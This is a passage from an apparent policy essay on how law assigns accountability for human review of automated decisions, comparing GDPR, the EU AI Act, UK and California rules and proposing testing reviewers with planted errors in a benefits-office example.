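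Under an older California rule, an insurer that refuses a request for treatment must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the health professional responsible. This gives the reviewer an audience that is well informed, can ask about the medical reasons, and has a legitimate interest in the answer. The doctor falls short of Lerner and Tetlock's ideal audience in one respect, because the reviewer knows that the doctor wants approval. The reviewer also answers to the insurer, which pays their salary and may want the opposite.

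The table puts the same questions to each set of rules.

| Rule | Who answers | To whom | For what | Audience for the reviewer's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation | Regulators, courts and the person affected | Making significant decisions without human involvement | None required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider and the deployer | Regulators | A system that people can oversee, and competent overseers | None required |
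| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The organisation | The ICO, courts and the person affected | Safeguards when human involvement is not meaningful | None required |
| California privacy rules | The business | State regulators | Notices, access and opt-outs when no one properly reviews the output | None required |
| California health insurance law | The insurer | State regulators | Having a qualified professional decide | The patient's doctor, who can telephone |

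### Dividing the responsibility

These laws mostly hold the organisation accountable for having a suitable reviewer. They could instead hold it accountable for whether its reviewers catch errors, and each reviewer only for what they could control.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. The piece begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes when it alerted the person behind the wheel 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late for anyone to react.

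But the driver could have been watching the road before the alert. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and that Uber, which was testing the car, had not adequately supervised its drivers. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors found no basis to charge Uber. Under a divided system, she would answer for looking at her phone, and Uber would answer for relying on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving without testing whether people can do that.

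The same reasoning applies to a wrong refusal in the benefits office.

| Why the error got through | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The caseworker had one minute for the file | The manager who set the caseload |
| The bank statement was missing from the file | The office |
| The screen hid the figures that the system had used | The office and the system's supplier |
| The statement was a convincing forgery | Not the caseworker, unless training covered this kind of forgery |
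| The caseworker had time but did not open the statement | The caseworker |
| The caseworker saw the back payment and approved the refusal anyway | The caseworker, and also the office if many colleagues do the same |

This division should encourage checking more than a general threat of blame does. Caseworkers have a reason to spend five minutes on the right documents if they know that doing so will protect them, but they might conclude that checking makes little difference if they expect to be blamed for forgeries as well. The division also gives them a reason to report impossible workloads, because an unreported problem could look like their own negligence.

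It could also give them a new excuse. A caseworker who didn't open the statement might claim to have been too busy, and the office might disagree. Someone independent would need records of the caseload to settle the dispute.

The organisation needs evidence that its review process works. It could get this by deliberately adding errors to the AI decisions that caseworkers review, as long as caseworkers check them under their normal workload and the office also reports how many sound decisions they overturn.

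Even when human review improves decisions, the improvement may not justify the time it takes. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer's work on 1,000 files produced a net gain of 11 correct decisions. At five minutes a file, that work takes about 83 hours, or more than seven hours for each correct decision gained. An office might prevent or correct more errors by spending that time improving how the system handles back payments, or helping refused claimants to appeal. Green would want it to consider such alternatives before relying on human review.

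An organisation left to test its own reviewers would have reasons to avoid learning how many mistakes they miss. It could make the test easier by planting obvious errors, testing its best staff or choosing a quiet week. It might also not test at all, since a record showing that its reviewers miss most mistakes could help someone suing it. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not knowing, especially if an outside body chose the errors and the timing.

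No study described here has tried this combination, so the case for it rests on separate findings about accountability, workload and error detection. The combination also has a limit that better measurement can't remove. Green argues that a well-run review makes it harder to object to a system that should not exist, such as one that enforces an unjust rule accurately. A caseworker can catch a miscounted back payment, but if the legal income limit is too low, a correct refusal will still leave the woman unable to pay her rent.
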